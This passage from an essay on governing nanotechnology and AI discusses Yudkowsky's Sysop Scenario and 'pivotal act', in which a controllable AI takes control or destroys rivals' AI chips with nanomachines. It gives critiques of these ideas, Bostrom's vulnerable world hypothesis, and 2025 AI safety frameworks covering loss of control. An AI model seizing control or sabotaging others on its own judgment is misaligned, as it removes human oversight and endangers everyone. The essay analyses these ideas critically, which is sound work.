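Even if the first AI were safe, somebody might build a dangerous one the following year. One proposal is to have the safe AI prevent this, possibly with nanotechnology.

*Creating Friendly AI* contains an early version called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator of a computer network. A friendly AI would develop nanotechnology as fast as it could and act as a kind of operating system for the whole Solar System. People could do as they liked with whatever they owned, except that it would not work as a weapon against a neighbour. Yudkowsky argued that a world of many independent superhuman AIs would not last. He compared it to turning over cards, where sooner or later an aggressive AI would come up and overwhelm everyone without perfect defences. Even with perfect defences, someone behind them could torture people and nobody could intervene.

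He listed objections himself, among them that no single entity can be trusted with such power and that relying on one entity for everything is unsafe. He answered that these are factual claims, so if they are true, a friendly AI will work that out and choose another arrangement without its programmers having to decide. But that answer assumes the AI is as wise and friendly as the programmers hope. If they have made a mistake, they would discover it only after the AI had taken control of everything.

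Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a more limited version. He thinks that whoever first has a controllable AI must carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop others from building a deadly one. His example is using nanomachines to destroy the world's advanced AI chips. He means it to show how powerful the act would have to be, and says nobody should actually do it, partly because machines that had to search the whole world would be needlessly hard to make safe.

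Andrew Critch argued against such plans in a forum post the same year. A company that intends to disable everyone else's computers gives its rivals and its own government good reason to fear it. They may then move faster or refuse to share safety research, which makes the original danger worse. He preferred to reach the same result through many institutions acting openly. Paul Christiano also thought the idea was misguided. He expected safe AI systems to reduce the danger gradually by helping with safety research, showing people the risks and taking up opportunities that a dangerous AI might otherwise use.

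Their objections are strong while there is time to act openly. They would be weaker if a deadly AI were a few weeks away and governments refused to do anything. But a company that has just built a powerful AI is badly placed to judge whether it faces that situation, because that belief would give it an excuse to take over.

Bostrom had considered a similar emergency in 2002, in which states would do the enforcing. He imagined that a laboratory had built an assembler, that dangerous replicators would be much easier to make than defences, and that other laboratories were close behind. He thought countries should then agree to limit and monitor assemblers, and should force any that could not be persuaded to comply. He argued that a country going ahead without controls would endanger the world more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. He also thought that the force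 should be no greater than necessary and that its victims might deserve compensation.

Yudkowsky applied much the same reasoning to data centres in 2023. A coalition of governments is more legitimate than one company, since at least some of its members answer to voters. But the policy depends on the prediction behind it being accurate. If governments had believed the forecasts of 1999, they might have bombed laboratories to stop a technology that still doesn't exist.

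### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, but he thinks this is mostly luck, because nobody knew beforehand that nuclear weapons would need materials so hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb in a kitchen.

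According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its worst problems of cooperation, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's output for more than ten years.

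Two of his types of vulnerability closely match the fears about nanofactories. In one, mass destruction becomes easy enough for a small group or a single person to cause. In the other, powerful states gain a strong incentive to strike first. Better policing would help with the first, and the second would require some form of effective global government.

The policing would have to be almost perfect. If one person in 100 million wanted to destroy civilisation and had the means, there would be about 80 such people alive today. To have a 99% chance of stopping all of them, the police could miss only about one attempt in 8,000. Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an official if it detects something suspicious.

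Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that anyone should build this system now. But the objections to the system are serious. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officials would have to investigate 80,000 innocent people a day. A government that could watch everyone could also find all its opponents before they organised. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing in the same 2008 Oxford book as Phoenix and Treder, warned that a totalitarian world government might never fall, because no free country would be left to compete with it. He guessed there was a 5% chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. A permanent tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.

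In 2002, Bostrom recommended surveillance technology as a way to reduce many risks, but added in a footnote that dictators could misuse it. He supported the writer David Brin's idea of "two-way transparency", in which the public can also watch the agencies that watch them. That would help in a country with courts and a free press, but a dictatorship could stop the public from watching its agencies while continuing to watch the public.

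The hypothesis is most useful as a warning to act early, because if a cheap means of mass destruction is possible, governments will have far more options before anyone invents it than afterwards. But the hypothesis provides no evidence that nanotechnology is such a means. A state that adopted universal surveillance because of a machine nobody knows how to build would accept a definite harm to avoid an uncertain danger. Guarding the few places able to build such a machine would do much less harm.

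### Stopping before there is anything to stop

Biologists recently tried something like this with mirror life. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, but concluded that they might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, and could cause enormous harm. They asked researchers not to create such bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless convincing evidence showed that it would be safe.

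This shows that scientists can ask for restraint before a technology exists, and that the people best able to build it may join them. It is also a good model for where to draw the line, because the scientists objected only to making a mirror organism that could live and reproduce, not to making single mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. The equivalent line for nanotechnology would be between a nanofactory and a free-living replicator, where Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler had wanted it.

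The case for restraint was easier to make for mirror life, though. Biologists already knew a great deal about immune systems and bacteria, whereas nobody has measured how an artificial replicator behaves outdoors. Giving up mirror bacteria also means losing very little. The mirror life precedent therefore supports a ban on free-living replicators much better than a ban on nanofactories, which would be valuable and are also the more likely source of weapons. It is too early to say how well the restraint will hold once the work becomes easier.

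### What the rules for AI cover

If a superhuman AI is the most likely inventor of molecular machines, rules for AI may matter more than rules for nanotechnology. The rules in place in 2025 are mostly about other dangers.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must examine. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, defines catastrophic risk by the number of people killed or injured, the cost of the damage and how the AI contributes to the harm. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own safety frameworks, which they revise often. The table gives the main categories in these documents as they stood in 2025.

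| Document | Main dangers it names |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| California's act | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes by an unsupervised AI; evading human control |
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI improving itself |
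| Google DeepMind's framework | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research by AI; resistance to human control |
| Anthropic's policy | The same four kinds of weapon; AI research by AI |

Nanotechnology is not one of these categories. The European Union's AI Act mentions the danger of "self-replicating", but the term refers to AI models that copy themselves, not molecular machines.

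General wording would still cover some cases. If an unsupervised AI killed people with molecular machines, California's definition would apply, because the same act by a person would be murder. The categories for loss of control and for AI research would probably restrict an AI long before it could design a nanofactory. The European code also requires developers to look for serious risks beyond the four it names.

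The clearest gap is that an obedient AI could help its owner design a nanofactory, or the ordinary drones that such a factory could make in huge numbers, because neither is obviously a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons have nearly the same gap.

For now the gap does little harm. A company can test whether its AI would help a beginner make a known poison, but no one knows how to build an assembler, so an AI has no instructions to reveal. A company could still add a short test of how well its AI predicts reactions like CBN's, and repeat it with each new model.

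Naming nanotechnology in the rules would not solve the harder problem of ensuring by law that an AI is friendly. An inspector can check whether a replicator's instructions are encrypted, as the Foresight guidelines recommend, but in 2001 Yudkowsky could think of no legal requirement that a court could check and that would also guarantee a friendly AI. AI rules mostly deal with this by requiring tests and reports, so their value depends on how good the tests are.

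### How much effort does the problem deserve?

In its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy suggested that a donor could try to influence the direction of the research or pay for work on policy. Possible aims included getting scientists to agree on whether APM is feasible, finding good ways to develop it, and reducing the danger from military uses. But Open Philanthropy was very unsure whether speeding up APM would do more good than harm, and doubted that policy research would achieve much while scientists disagreed about whether APM could work. It makes sense to settle feasibility first, because a government is unlikely to negotiate about something its own advisers call impossible.

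In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published a short profile of the problem, based largely on Open Philanthropy's review and on work by Ben Snodin. The charity now lists work on APM as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. Snodin guessed that advanced nanotechnology has a 20–70% chance of being possible in principle and a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040, though he called the second guess unstable. These guesses imply that if the technology is possible, it has a 6–25% chance of arriving by 2040. He also estimated that the equivalent of about one person was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy worldwide. 80,000 Hours thought that at least two or three people should be.

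The charity gave several reasons for not recommending more. It may be too early for the work to make a difference, and drawing attention to the technology might speed up its development. Pandemics, nuclear war and AI seemed more pressing. If automated research made nanotechnology arrive sooner, the automation would itself transform the world, and plans made now might no longer apply. The charity was also unsure whether APM would be good or bad overall, since it might improve medicine and replace nuclear weapons with less destructive ones. This uncertainty is a problem for differential development, which requires knowing which technologies to slow down.

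Two or three people still seems a reasonable number. It would be hard to justify a much larger effort by how much is at stake, because that argument could justify spending any amount. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* makes fun of the argument by supposing that the future could hold 10⁵² lives and that a friendly AI project has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them. That is equivalent to saving a trillion people, so at $3,000 a life the world should spend $3 quadrillion. The essay then asks for a million dollars a year. The multiplication is correct, but nobody can tell a chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ from one of 10⁻⁶⁰, and the second would make the project worth far less than a dollar.

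80,000 Hours also expected plenty of warning, such as companies forming to work on the technology. CBN is one, yet even titotal overlooked it in 2023. One of the few people working on strategy could read new patents and papers each year, check how many kinds of reaction work and how reliably, and tell governments if any laboratory began using its machines to make more machines.
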